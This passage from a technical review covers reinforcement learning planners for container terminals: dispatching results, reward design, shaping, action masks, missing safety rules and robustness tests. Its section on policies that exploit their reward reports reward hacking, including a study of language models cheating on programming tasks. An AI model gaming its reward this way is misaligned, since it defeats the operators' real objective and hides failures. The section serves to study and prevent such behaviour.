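| Distance from the free truck to the crane | How soon the truck could reach it |
| Distance from the free truck to the container's pickup point | How far the truck would drive empty |
| Transport distance of the crane's second task | How long the next truck will be on the road |
| Trucks working for the crane | Its current supply of trucks |
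| Trucks heading to the crane | Its supply in the next few minutes |
| Queue at the crane | Trucks it can serve at once |
| Queue at the yard block of the first task | Likely delay in the yard |
| Loading or unloading (two numbers) | The two types need trucks in different patterns |

With 16 active cranes, the policy receives a table of 16 rows and ten columns and chooses a row. When a crane has no tasks left, its row disappears, so the policy needs no action mask. Unlike a hyper-heuristic, the policy can send the truck to any active crane.

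The ten numbers given to the policy include the distance to a crane but no times, such as how long the drive will take or when the crane will finish its current container.

The input also omits the terminal's rule that each quay crane must serve trucks in the order in which the dispatcher assigned them. A crane may therefore stand idle with trucks waiting under it because the next truck in the order is still on the road. Jin and colleagues found that this rule can cause considerable idle time even with a well-trained policy. They suggest that future work make the policy aware of such constraints.

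### A network that imitates the port's own rule

The number of active cranes changes during a job, so the network has to accept inputs of different lengths. It uses a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes the cranes one at a time in their order along the quay and carries information from each crane to the next. It does this in both directions, so its description of each crane can reflect the cranes on either side. An attention layer then compares all the cranes, and the network turns the results into a probability for each.

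To avoid starting from random decisions, Jin and colleagues first trained a separate network, the expert network, to imitate the heuristic that Chen and colleagues designed for the port in 2016.

In this stage, the expert network dispatches trucks in the simulator, and the heuristic names the crane it would have chosen in each situation. Training minimises

L = −Σₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the probability that the network gave to the heuristic's choice at decision t. If the network gave it a probability of 0.9, the loss for that decision is 0.11, and at 0.1 it is 2.3. Because the network's own decisions determine which situations come up, it also learns what the heuristic would do after a mistake.

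The team then fixed the expert network's weights and connected it to a second network of similar design, which learns by PPO. The expert network supplies 512 numbers per crane, which a small network called the gate scales according to the current situation. Training can therefore determine when and how much the policy relies on the heuristic.

Each PPO iteration simulates one problem ten times and then updates the weights ten times. If ρ is an action's new probability divided by its old one, and A is its advantage (how much better than expected it turned out), PPO maximises

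min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) A)

where the clip function keeps ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. If an action had a probability of 0.30 and turned out well, raising it beyond 0.36 brings no further benefit in that iteration.

Without the expert network, the policy started out worse than random dispatching and needed about 500 iterations to overtake the port heuristic. With it, the policy matched the heuristic after about 100 iterations. After 650, it outperformed the best policy trained without the network. Jin reports about one minute per iteration on a single high-end graphics processor, so the full 2,000 iterations of the simpler version took about 33 hours.

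### A reward that can favour the wrong crane

Jin and colleagues found that the obvious reward for a dispatching decision, minus the time the chosen crane stands idle before it starts that task, could mislead training. The policy may learn to prefer a crane with a long queue to one that is about to run out of trucks, even though the rewards add up to minus the total idle time, which is the objective.

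An example with invented numbers shows how. A truck becomes free at minute 0 and is five minutes from each of two unloading cranes. Crane A has enough trucks queued to stay busy until minute 12. Crane B finishes with its last truck at minute 1, and no other truck is on the way. A second truck, also five minutes from both cranes, becomes free at minute 3.

| | First truck to A, second to B | First truck to B, second to A |
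|---|---|---|
| Reward for the first decision | 0 | −4 |
| Reward for the second decision | −7 | 0 |
| Total | −7 | −4 |

Sending the first truck to A brings no immediate penalty, because the truck joins a queue and A never stops. Sending it to B brings a penalty of 4, because B has already been idle for four minutes when the truck arrives. A policy that maximizes only the immediate reward therefore sends the truck to A and leaves B idle for seven minutes.

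The total still ranks the two plans correctly, so the error comes from giving later rewards too little weight. If the terminal makes a decision every ten seconds, 18 decisions separate the two trucks. With a discount factor of 0.95, the later penalty of 7 counts as only 2.8, less than the immediate penalty of 4, so training favours A.

Jin and colleagues solved this by giving every decision in a simulated run the same advantage:

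A = Rₙ − b

where Rₙ is the total reward of run n and b is the average total of the ten runs in that iteration. If a run ends with 21,000 seconds of idle time and the average is 22,000, each of its decisions has an advantage of +1,000. Training can then no longer prefer a decision for its own reward if it makes the total worse.

The total also captures the delay that a truck sent out now may cause to another already on the road. The resulting idle time counts against the earlier decision to send the other truck, even though that decision didn't cause it. An ordinary return for the current decision would miss this idle time because it includes only rewards from that decision onward.

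The disadvantage is that the feedback is very coarse. Ten runs of 400 tasks contain 4,000 decisions but only ten different totals. Training makes a bad decision more likely if it occurred in a good run, and can separate good decisions from bad ones only by averaging over many runs. With 800 tasks, each total covers twice as many decisions. The planner for the U-shaped terminal avoided this problem by rewarding each decision with the change in the estimated makespan.

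Jin also tried reward shaping, which adds small rewards for helpful intermediate steps. The results were worse, and Jin's explanation is that too many extra rewards sometimes steer training away from the real objective.

### Results under familiar conditions

The main test used the same six configurations as training, with 100 random seeds for each. Each configuration has 400 or 800 tasks, 60 to 80 trucks and 16 or 20 quay cranes, and they also differ in how the containers are spread over the yard. The table gives the total idle time of all quay cranes, averaged over the six configurations. The result without the expert network is from Jin's thesis.

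| Dispatching method | Idle time (seconds) | Compared with the port heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest distance | 67,877 | +105% |
| Most tasks left | 47,308 | +43% |
| Shortest queue | 44,241 | +33% |
| Fixed group of trucks per crane | 41,005 | +24% |
| Random choice | 40,323 | +22% |
| Crane with the fewest trucks supplying it | 34,069 | +3% |
| Port heuristic | 33,152 | – |
| Genetic programming | 32,235 | −3% |
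| Learned hyper-heuristic | 31,484 | −5% |
| Learned policy without expert network | 29,880 | −10% |
| Learned policy | 29,306 | −12% |

The learned policy beat all nine competing methods in every configuration. Its idle time was 57 per cent lower than that of shortest distance, but that rule is a weak baseline because it does much worse than choosing at random. Three of the other simple rules are also worse than random choice, one only slightly. The port heuristic, genetic programming and the hyper-heuristic are far better baselines. The team trained the last two in the same simulator on the same problems.

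Most of the improvement comes from learning to choose cranes directly. The expert network mainly speeds up training. It lowers the average by only another 2 per cent, and in one of the six configurations the policy did slightly better without it.

Random variation in the simulation cannot explain these differences. For the version without the expert network, the 100 runs had a standard deviation of 955 to 1,869 seconds, depending on the configuration, so each average has a standard error below 200 seconds. But the seeds varied only the simulated operation, not the training. Another training run might produce a better or worse policy, and Jin notes that performance sometimes fluctuated sharply during training.

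In the configuration with 60 trucks, 16 cranes and 400 tasks, the policy saved 3,730 seconds compared with the port heuristic, or almost four minutes per crane. A crane's finishing time is its handling time plus its idle time, so the average crane would finish its 25 tasks that much sooner. How much sooner the ship could leave depends on its slowest crane, and the objective gives that crane no extra weight.

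In a later test of this configuration, the port heuristic's idle time was 24,390 seconds with 60 trucks and 20,762 seconds with 70. The learned policy's idle time was 21,153 seconds with 60 trucks. Under these conditions, switching to the learned policy reduced idle time slightly less than adding ten trucks and their drivers.

The team also estimated how much better any dispatcher could do. For one fixed case per configuration, they ran a local search for up to 72 hours to improve the complete sequence of decisions, keeping the random events the same each time. The policy's idle time was 4 to 10 per cent higher than the search's. The comparison favoured the search, which could adapt its plan to delays that a real dispatcher would not know about in advance. But a local search may not find the best plan, so the gap between the policy and the best plan with perfect foresight could be larger.

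### Trading idle time for less empty driving

A policy trained only on idle time has no reason to save fuel. In a second version, Jin added the distance that trucks drive empty and let the terminal set a weight for each objective. For weights p₁ and p₂, training minimises

max(p₁ |o₁ − z₁|, p₂ |o₂ − z₂|)

where o₁ and o₂ are the idle time and empty distance, and z₁ and z₂ are ideal values slightly better than either objective can reach. Jin preferred this to a weighted sum because, with suitable weights, it can find every efficient compromise, meaning one where neither objective can improve without making the other worse.

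The weights are part of the network's input, so a dispatcher can change them during operation without retraining the network. In early experiments, the weights tended to have little effect on the network's output when they were simply added to the list of inputs. Jin therefore had the network turn the weights into a longer vector and multiply each crane's description by it, so that changing the weights affects every part of the description.

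The table gives results for a case with 28 quay cranes, 120 trucks and 700 tasks. The network had trained on 11 pairs of weights, including these four.

| Weight on idle time | Weight on empty driving | Idle time per crane (minutes) | Empty distance per task (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 13.04 | 799 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 13.26 | 703 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 15.97 | 600 |
| 0.0 | 1.0 | 21.06 | 500 |

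The second row looks like a good trade-off, with 12 per cent less empty driving for less than 2 per cent more idle time. The network also produced sensible compromises for weights it had not trained on. One pair, 0.97 and 0.03, gave 12.91 minutes and 790 metres. This is better on both measures than putting all the weight on idle time, so the network had not found the best policy for the first row. A separate policy trained only on idle time reached 12.16 minutes, so the flexible network's idle time is about 7 per cent longer when all the weight is on that measure.

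### More cranes, more trucks and longer task lists

Jin and colleagues tested how well two policies generalised: the policy trained on all six configurations and another trained only on the base configuration of 60 trucks, 16 cranes and 400 tasks. They started from the base configuration and changed one number at a time. The table gives the reduction in idle time relative to the port heuristic under the same conditions.

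| Configuration | Port heuristic (seconds) | Gain, trained on six | Gain, trained on base only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cranes | 7,786 | 7.7% | 3.9% |
| 12 cranes | 13,972 | 10.3% | 13.8% |
| Base: 16 cranes, 60 trucks, 400 tasks | 24,390 | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| 20 cranes | 30,850 | 15.8% | 10.3% |
| 24 cranes | 40,145 | 12.4% | 7.5% |
| 28 cranes | 49,700 | 11.2% | not reported |
| 80 trucks | 16,716 | 10.5% | 8.7% |
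| 100 trucks | 13,658 | 6.8% | 3.9% |
| 800 tasks | 46,628 | 12.9% | not reported |
| 1,200 tasks | 67,735 | 5.2% | not reported |

The policy beat the port heuristic in every row, including those outside its training range, and Jin and colleagues take this as evidence that it generalises well. However, the gain varies widely.

The policy trained only on the base configuration performs better on that configuration and with 12 cranes. The policy trained on six configurations performs better in every other case in the table. With 24 cranes, a number not used in training either policy, it gained 12.4 per cent, while the base-only policy gained 7.5 per cent. Broader training therefore raised the gain by 4.9 percentage points in this unfamiliar case but lowered it by 3.6 points under the base conditions. Which policy suits a terminal better depends on how often its conditions change. Domain randomisation,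 covered in a later section, extends this approach by deliberately varying the training conditions.

The gain can also shrink because the problem is easier, even if the policy generalises well. With 100 trucks for 16 cranes, a truck is nearly always available, so even a mediocre dispatcher leaves little idle time to save. The policy trained on six configurations gained only 6.8 per cent in this case, so the other policy's fall from 16.9 to 3.9 per cent is partly due to the easier problem. For the base configuration, Jin and colleagues suggest 4.5 to 5.2 trucks per crane as a reasonable compromise, where idle time is fairly low but a better dispatcher can still reduce it.

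The fall from 12.9 per cent at 800 tasks to 5.2 per cent at 1,200 is harder to explain this way, because the numbers of trucks and cranes stay the same. At 1,200 tasks, the policy was only 68 seconds ahead of the hyper-heuristic, a difference of 0.1 per cent. Jin and colleagues think the effects of poor decisions have more time to build up when task lists are long.

Unfamiliar inputs are another possible cause. If the 1,200 tasks are divided evenly, each of the 16 cranes starts with 75, whereas the longest lists in training had about 50. For roughly the first third of the job, the policy's "tasks left" column would then contain values higher than any in training. Splitting the tasks into shorter lists released one after another would test this, since the total work would stay the same but the inputs would be familiar.

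### When trucks no longer drive at constant speed

Jin and colleagues state that they trained the policies with constant truck speeds and random crane times, then made truck speeds random too for the last test. This does not quite fit their description of the simulator, in which truck speeds are always random. However, the port heuristic, which involves no training, had 4 per cent more idle time than in the main test, so conditions did change.

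The table compares the two tests. Idle times are averages over the six configurations, and each gain is the average of the six percentage gains over the port heuristic.

| Method | Idle time, main test (seconds) | Idle time, random speeds (seconds) | Increase | Gain, main test | Gain, random speeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port heuristic | 33,152 | 34,502 | 4.1% | – | – |
| Genetic programming | 32,235 | 33,615 | 4.3% | 2.9% | 2.6% |
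| Learned hyper-heuristic | 31,484 | 34,257 | 8.8% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| Learned policy | 29,306 | 32,672 | 11.5% | 11.7% | 5.3% |

Jin and colleagues emphasise that the learned policy still had the lowest idle time in all six configurations, and conclude that it is robust to unknown uncertainty. A terminal choosing among these four methods would still choose it.

But with random speeds, the policy lost more than half of its advantage over the port heuristic, saving about 1,830 seconds compared with about 3,850 in the main test. The hyper-heuristic lost nearly all of its advantage and did worse than the port heuristic in two of the six configurations. Jin and colleagues attribute this to heavier congestion in the yard and to the limited set of rules from which the hyper-heuristic can choose.

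That limit cannot explain why the learned policy's idle time rose even more. One possible reason is that its inputs contain distances but no times. At constant speed, the policy can infer from a distance how long a drive on an open road will take, so it can learn to send a truck that will arrive just before the crane needs it. With random speeds, the same truck may arrive late and leave the crane idle. Random speeds would do less harm to a rule that is less finely tuned to constant speed.

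It is also possible that random speeds leave less for any dispatcher to gain, because no dispatcher can plan around a delay that has not happened yet. The formulas from genetic programming are some evidence against this, because they came from the same training conditions and kept almost all of their advantage, although it was small to begin with.

To settle the question, the team would have to train a second policy with random truck speeds and test it on the same cases. If it gained 11 per cent, nearly all of the loss would be due to the mismatch between training and test. If it also gained only 5 per cent, the new conditions themselves would be the cause, and retraining would not help. Jin and colleagues do not report this comparison.

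## Errors in the reward and missing constraints

A planner can serve a terminal badly even under its training conditions. Training only raises the reward, so it doesn't directly improve performance on aims that the reward omits. If the simulator lacks a rule that real cranes and crews must follow, the policy can also learn plans that nobody can carry out.

### The usual measures and how they conflict

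| Measure | What it counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Relocations | Unproductive container moves | How long trucks wait |
| Quay crane idle time | Time the crane waits for vehicles | Fuel, empty driving and outside trucks |
| Makespan | When the last job ends | Delays to all earlier jobs |
| Truck waiting | Total or average time at the block | One truck with a very long wait |
| Energy | Electricity and fuel | Which jobs are urgent |

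Suppose a yard crane has to load two containers, X and Y, onto trucks from outside the port. Y is on top of X. The truck for X is already at the block, but the truck for Y will arrive in six minutes. Each container move takes two minutes.

The crane can move Y to an empty stack immediately, load X, and then load Y when Y's truck arrives. Or it can wait for Y's truck, load Y directly onto it, and then load X.

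| | Serve X now | Wait for Y's truck |
|---|---|---|
| Relocations | 1 | 0 |
| Container lifts | 3 | 2 |
| Trucks' total time at the block (minutes) | 6 | 12 |
| Yard crane idle time (minutes) | 2 | 6 |
| Last job finished at minute | 8 | 10 |

Waiting saves a relocation but doubles the trucks' time at the block. If the reward were only −1 per relocation and the policy could choose the job order, it would learn to wait for Y's truck even if that truck were six hours away.

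Waiting probably saves energy too, since lifting takes the largest share of the energy in container handling, according to *Crane Scheduling Problem with Energy Saving*. But the number of lifts is only a rough guide to energy use, because the order of the jobs also matters. A crane with an energy buffer can store the energy released when it lowers a container and use it for the next lift, unless it travels too far in between.

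Similar conflicts appear in test results. In the largest scenario of *A Benchmark Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, the best algorithm needed fewer relocations under central control but finished sooner with separate agents.

### How a weight reverses the decision

The usual way to combine several measures is a weighted sum:

r = −(w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …)

where each m is a measure and each w its weight. In the example, let each minute of truck time cost 1 and each relocation cost w. Serving X now costs 6 + w, and waiting for Y's truck costs 12.

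| Weight on a relocation | Cost of serving X now | Cost of waiting | Preferred plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 12 | Serve X now |
| 8 | 14 | 12 | Wait |

The preference changes at w = 6, where one relocation counts as much as six minutes of a truck's time. Choosing the weight is therefore a business decision, even if a programmer makes it while trying to get training to work.

The right value of w also depends on the unit of time. If the programmer starts measuring truck time in seconds but leaves w at 8, a relocation counts only as much as eight seconds of truck time. The costs become 368 and 720, and the policy goes back to serving X now.

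### Substitutes for the real objective

Sometimes the reward replaces the real objective with something easier to learn from. The factory scheduler in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI* (2024) is mainly supposed to prevent idle time, but its reward penalises the ratio between a product's demand over the next 24 hours and the time its buffer stock will last. This gave much better training results than penalising idle time directly, because the ratio worsens before anything stops. The reward also includes a penalty when any product's stock would last less than 30 minutes, and a weighted penalty for setting up machines.

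A badly chosen substitute reward can do considerable harm. Van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang tested this on factory schedules in *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), using a method that learns from stored schedules instead of from trial and error in a simulator. Their standard reward for each decision is minus the amount it adds to the makespan so far. In one variant, every decision that increased the makespan received a reward of −1, however large the increase. In another, the policy received the correct makespan only at the end.

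| Reward | Average excess over the best known makespan |
|---|---|
| Minus the increase in makespan | 11.6–11.9% |
| −1 for any increase | 17.6–20.5% |
| Minus the makespan, only at the end | 12.9–13.7% |

The ranges cover four sets of training data. The second reward misleads because it counts how often a plan adds time but ignores how much. A plan that adds two minutes twice gets a penalty of 2, while a plan that adds ten minutes once gets a penalty of only 1, although it finishes six minutes later. In this test, frequent but wrong feedback did far more harm than correct feedback that came late.

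### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Late feedback still slows training, so researchers often add bonuses through reward shaping. Suppose a crane may move any top container, and each relocation incurs a penalty of 1. A programmer adds a bonus of 3 for any move that reduces the number of blocking containers. Container 9 is on top of container 8, next to an empty stack.

Moving container 9 to the empty stack gives a reward of −1 + 3 = 2, and moving it back gives −1. Each round trip therefore adds 1 to the total reward, so unless something limits the number of moves, the best policy is to move it back and forth forever.

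Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave a form of bonus that avoids this:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the potential Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state, and s and s′ are the states before and after the action. With γ = 1 and Φ equal to −3 times the number of blocking containers, moving container 9 away still earns 2. But moving it back now loses 1 + 3 = 4, so the round trip loses 2, as it would with no bonus.

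The same cancellation happens over a whole job. If the job ends after T decisions, the discounted bonuses add up to

F₀ + γF₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹F_{T−1} = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If Φ is zero at the end, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every plan receives the same total bonus, so the best plan stays the best.

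The action values change in an equally simple way, as Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, explains:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

All actions in a state lose the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. This holds for any policy, so a nearly optimal policy also remains nearly optimal.

Learning would be easiest if the potential Φ were the true value of each state. Nobody knows that value in advance, but an estimate helps. For the relocation problem, a natural choice is the negative of the number of blocking containers, because that number is a simple bound on the relocations remaining. The planner for the U-shaped terminal already uses a reward of this type, with the negative of the estimated makespan as its potential.

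Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy, unless more is known about the problem. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that bonuses given at every step can favour longer runs or a delayed finish. A bonus given once cannot accumulate, but it can still change which plan scores best. For example, a bonus of 3 for emptying a stack would justify two unnecessary relocations.

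*Scalability and Performance Trade-offs Between Q-Learning and Parallel Intensified Simulated Annealing* (2026) states that reward shaping must preserve the best policy, but then proposes a weighted extra term for partial progress, machine use or reduced idle time. Such a term preserves the best policy only if it happens to have the potential-based form. At a terminal, a bonus for keeping a yard crane busy could reward relocations, since they also keep the crane busy.

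Another way to limit the damage is to phase out the extra reward. *Genetic Programming with Reinforcement Learning Trained Transformer for Real-World Dynamic Scheduling Problems* (2025) does this for port trucks. It reports that training may not converge when the reward is simply the objective, so it adds shaping and imitation of expert heuristics, then gradually reduces their influence. Jin, however, found that shaping made the Ningbo-Zhoushan dispatcher worse.

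Potential-based shaping cannot correct a wrong objective, even with a correct potential. If the weight on relocations is too high, shaping preserves the policy that is best for that weight.

### Policies that exploit their reward

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reward hacking as exploiting a loophole in the reward instead of solving the intended task. A policy can also exploit a fault in the simulator, such as one that lets a vehicle drive through a wall.

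Researchers have observed reward hacking in other fields. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023), researchers trained a policy to create dangerous situations for a simulated mobile robot, so they could find weaknesses in its safety. The reward added up the risk over time, and the policy learned to repeat medium-risk situations instead of causing collisions. Ending such runs early reduced the problem but did not remove it. The researchers then rewarded only the highest risk reached in a run. They found no further reward hacking in those tests, and the policy produced more varied collisions.

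Chance can also affect when such behaviour starts. *SimHack* (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming tasks across 33 training set-ups. A model's initial tendency to cheat was not enough to predict when detectable reward hacking would begin, because the set-up and random variation in training also mattered. A single training run without detectable reward hacking is therefore weak evidence that a reward has no loopholes.

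Nobody appears to have documented a planner exploiting its reward or simulator in a container terminal or in factory scheduling, although an isolated report may exist. The closest terminal example is Wei and colleagues' relocation policy, which kept repeating impossible moves until they added a penalty. Those moves earned nothing and each already subtracted 0.1 from the total reward, so the policy was stuck rather than exploiting a loophole. The Ningbo-Zhoushan dispatcher's trouble with its idle-time reward was also a problem of assigning credit to decisions, not exploitation.

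Terminal planners may have this problem despite the lack of reported cases, because a team that records only the reward would see a training run that looks successful. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends logging the real measures separately.

Suppose the reward depends on the average wait of the trucks served by the end of a simulated shift. Nine trucks wait five minutes each, and a tenth, whose container is deep in a stack, would wait 25. The average is seven minutes if all ten are served and five if the tenth is not, so the reward favors leaving it unserved. *Deep Back-Filling* (2024), a study of scheduling on computer clusters, prevents this kind of neglect by including waiting time in both the policy's input and its reward.

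Some of the simulators described earlier also have potential loopholes. One puts every shuffled container back in its original stack, and another has no rule against cranes crossing. A policy could learn to depend on either simplification without losing any reward.

### Penalties and action masks

A programmer can discourage forbidden actions with a penalty or remove them with an action mask. A penalty only lowers the reward for the action. Suppose that moving two yard cranes too close together would save 40 seconds of truck waiting and that the reward deducts one point per second of waiting. If the penalty is 30 points, the policy that maximizes reward breaks the rule, because doing so gains 10 points overall.

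A large penalty may not be enough either if it applies only to the resulting accident. If moving too close causes a collision once in 1,000 times and the penalty for a collision is 10,000 points, the average penalty is just 10 points, less than the 40 points gained. Very large penalties can also hinder training, because an untrained policy breaks rules often and the penalties can hide the smaller differences in reward between good and bad permitted actions.

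*Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) compares these methods. Penalties needed delicate tuning and worked much worse as the number of actions grew. Discarding forbidden actions after the network had chosen them worked only when there were few actions.

A proper mask changes the probabilities with which the policy chooses actions. For example, if a network gives two permitted actions scores of 1 and 0, and a forbidden action a score of 2, the policy without a mask chooses them with probabilities of 24, 9 and 67 per cent. With the mask, these become 73, 27 and 0 per cent, and training uses the new values. If the program only discards forbidden choices after the policy makes them, the network still gives the forbidden action a probability of 67 per cent, which training lowers slowly.

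*Deep Back-Filling* instead treats a forbidden choice as a decision to wait. The system moves on to the next job arrival or completion, and the policy receives a negative reward. This prevents the forbidden action, but each such choice wastes an opportunity to start a job.

### Rules missing from the mask

A mask enforces a rule at every decision, but only if a programmer has included that rule and the data are correct. Van Remmerden and colleagues state that their policy obeys the rules in their factory model but cannot allow for constraints that the model leaves out. The table gives some of their examples with possible equivalents at a terminal.

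| Constraint missing from the factory model | Possible equivalent at a terminal |
|---|---|
| Setup times that depend on the previous job | A crane must change its lifting attachment for oversized cargo |
| Planned maintenance | A crane is free at 13:50 but has a service at 14:00 |
| Workforce limits | A driver's shift ends before the job would |
| Availability of materials | Customs has not yet released a container |

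In each case the action looks possible when the policy chooses it, and the problem appears only when someone tries to carry it out. Errors in the data have the same effect. If the terminal operating system lists an occupied slot as empty, the mask will let the policy send a container there. Van Remmerden and colleagues warn that such errors can produce schedules that are valid in the model but impossible in practice.

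A mask that checks each action separately can also miss dangerous combinations. The deadlocked AGVs at the junction had all made permitted moves.

Excluding too many actions is a different mistake. *Solving the Job Shop Scheduling Problem with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes an optional filter that removes every operation that cannot start immediately. This keeps machines busy and gives the policy fewer choices, but it prevents a machine from waiting for a more important job. In the example with containers X and Y, this filter would force the crane to move Y at once, whatever the reward weights.

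The rules behind a mask usually come from outside the network, so the policy does not learn why an action is forbidden, as *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* notes. If a software error switches off part of the mask, the policy may therefore choose actions it never had to learn to avoid.

### Rules that nobody has written down

Programmers can include a rule only if someone tells them about it. Shinkyu Park, an engineering professor at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, told Arab News in November 2026 that artificial intelligence does not readily capture the safety rules that experienced staff know but seldom write down. One such rule might be not to berth a ship carrying hazardous cargo beside certain other vessels.

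Park described a possible problem, not an actual accident, but optimisation could make it worse than an occasional oversight. Suppose the berth beside one of those vessels is closest to the right yard block, so using it saves 20 minutes of driving. Staff accept the longer drive because they know the danger. A learned planner without the rule would tend to choose the closer berth every time, and a simulation would count the 20 minutes saved as an improvement over the staff's plan.

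Inverse reinforcement learning, which Zhang and Cai applied to container relocation, may recover some of these rules from past decisions. But the records may contain few ships with hazardous cargo, and they do not show whether staff avoided a berth for safety or because it was occupied.

Park suggests that large language models could help staff describe their rules in ordinary language and translate those rules into a form planning software can use. Park also thinks critical safety requirements should remain fixed constraints and people should make the final decisions.

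Park also recommends that ports track how often staff override the software's recommendations, alongside safety incidents and waiting times. If staff record their reasons, repeated overrides can point to a missing rule. A low override rate is harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the recommendations are good or that staff have stopped checking them.

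## What happens when conditions differ from training

A planner with a sound reward and a complete action mask can still perform badly when the terminal stops resembling its simulator, because the policy keeps applying whatever earned a high reward in training. A dispatching rule is just as rigid, but it usually depends on fewer facts, so fewer changes can make it perform badly.

### Five kinds of difference

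Demand can differ from training even when the machines are the same. After a storm, ships due over three days may all arrive in one day, and the yard fills up. A relocation policy trained on half-empty bays may have learned to use an empty stack whenever there is one, because another soon appeared. In a nearly full bay, using the last empty stack too early can force several extra relocations.

*Simulating Cognitive Smart Freight Corridors with Agent-Based Models and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of road freight, tested a surge of this kind by training a controller without disruptions, then doubling terminal demand for the last 70 per cent of each run.

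Travel time rose by 43 per cent in the baseline version of the corridor but did not rise in the version labelled "cognitive". Throughput in the cognitive version rose by 32 per cent, much less than the 70 per cent rise in total demand over the run.

Slower cranes change the dynamics, meaning the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a). Suppose strong wind slows a quay crane from two minutes per container to three. A dispatcher that learned to send it a truck every two minutes now sends ten more trucks an hour than the crane can serve, and other cranes may have too few. The policy's inputs can be the same as in training, although the same action now has a different result.

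Random variation in crane move times does much less harm than a lasting change. If each move randomly takes up to 30 per cent more or less time than planned, the errors mostly cancel, and the total time for 25 moves of equal planned length is typically off by 3 to 4 per cent. If wind makes every move take 30 per cent longer, the total is also 30 per cent longer.

*BOLT* (2026) tested random variation of this size in job-shop scheduling, which assigns the steps of factory jobs to machines. The test kept each plan's machines and job order, and started each step when the previous ones had finished. With the learned policy's plans, the makespan rose by only 1.7 per cent for 50 modules and 2.5 per cent for 80, and replanning brought no measurable gain. The policy did better than dispatching rules and worse than search methods at every noise level. All these results come from a single training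 run.

A new storage block or a broken crane changes the terminal's structure, and with it the possible states and actions. Even an attention-based network, which can accept an extra block, may not have trained with one so far from the quay. If the program leaves a broken crane in the input, the crane appears with no queue and many tasks left, which in training meant that a crane needed trucks. The policy may then keep sending trucks to a crane that cannot serve them.

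Wrong information changes the policy's input but not the terminal itself. Suppose the terminal operating system lists a container's departure as Friday, but its truck comes on Tuesday. A stacking policy may put containers leaving on Wednesday and Thursday on top of it, which would make sense if the record were correct. The crane then has to move them all on Tuesday to reach it. Such an error hurts performance more if the planner relies heavily on departure times.

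Simulator error affects a planner from its first day of use, even if the terminal never changes. In Wilk's simulator, as in that of Verma and colleagues, containers lifted out of the way return to their own stack, so they never block containers in other stacks. The simulator therefore undercounts relocations, and training does not reward the policy for choosing containers whose blockers can be moved without blocking others. Testing on new cases in the same simulator cannot reveal this error, because the test contains it too.

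### Ships that arrive later than reported

Geurts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for the Dynamic Berth Allocation Problem*, tested the effect of wrong arrival times on a planner that assigns ships to berths. This is a bachelor thesis from Delft University of Technology, and both supervisors had helped develop the planner. The agent uses a graph neural network that connects every ship with every berth. It can assign a waiting ship to a free berth, or skip and wait until another ship arrives or a berth becomes free. The cost to minimise is

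Σᵢ pᵢ (wᵢ + hᵢ)

where pᵢ is ship i's priority, wᵢ its waiting time and hᵢ its handling time at the chosen berth.

Geurts did not retrain the agent. The 216 simulated cases had 80 to 120 ships, five to 15 berths and three levels of congestion. For each ship still at sea, the agent received an estimated arrival time

t̂ᵢ = tᵢ − εᵢ, with εᵢ ≥ 0

where tᵢ is the true arrival time and εᵢ the error, so ships always came at or after the estimated time. Geurts changed the estimates rather than the actual arrivals because delaying the ships would also have changed the congestion in the port. Any extra cost could then come only from the wrong information.

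The errors took four forms: the same delay for every ship, normally distributed delays, exponential delays (mostly short, with a few very long), and a port-wide delay combined with individual ones. Their size ranged from zero to twice the average handling time. If that average is 24 hours, the smallest error level above zero is 1.5 hours and the largest is two days. This range is realistic, since Geurts cites a finding that nearly 40 per cent of ships arrive at least a day later than reported.

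Errors of up to one-eighth of the average handling time, or three hours in the example, made almost no difference. As errors grew from one-eighth to one-quarter, the average increase in cost nearly tripled. It then levelled off, and errors above half the average handling time did not consistently raise it further. The increase was still small, averaging less than one percentage point for each form of error.

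A uniform delay gave the most erratic results. Geurts suggests that early mistakes spread through the schedule, but the results may also be erratic partly because the uniform delay had only one run per case, while random delays had several. Losses were largest in the least congested ports, possibly because the decision to wait for an approaching ship matters more when few ships are already queued.

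Geurts attributes the small losses to the agent's limited options rather than to skilful anticipation. The agent cannot reserve a berth for a ship at sea, so a wrong estimate never ties up a berth in advance. At worst, it chooses badly among the waiting ships or skips until the next event. A planner that could reserve berths might gain more from accurate estimates and lose more from wrong ones.

Geurts compared the agent with two baselines: the same agent given the true arrival times, and simple rules that consider only ships already in port. Errors in the estimated arrival times cannot affect these rules, so their stable performance is not evidence of robustness. Geurts did not test another planner that uses estimated arrivals, such as an optimiser, so the results do not show whether the learned agent copes with wrong estimates better than conventional planning does.

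### Broken berths and broken machines

In *Reinforcement Learning for the Discrete Dynamic Berth Allocation Problem*, another Delft bachelor thesis, Kuklys (2026) tested the same agent on berth breakdowns, which its training had not included. Some breakdowns closed a berth and others slowed it down. The agent received no warning. A ship at a closed berth went back into the queue, kept its progress and could move to another berth.

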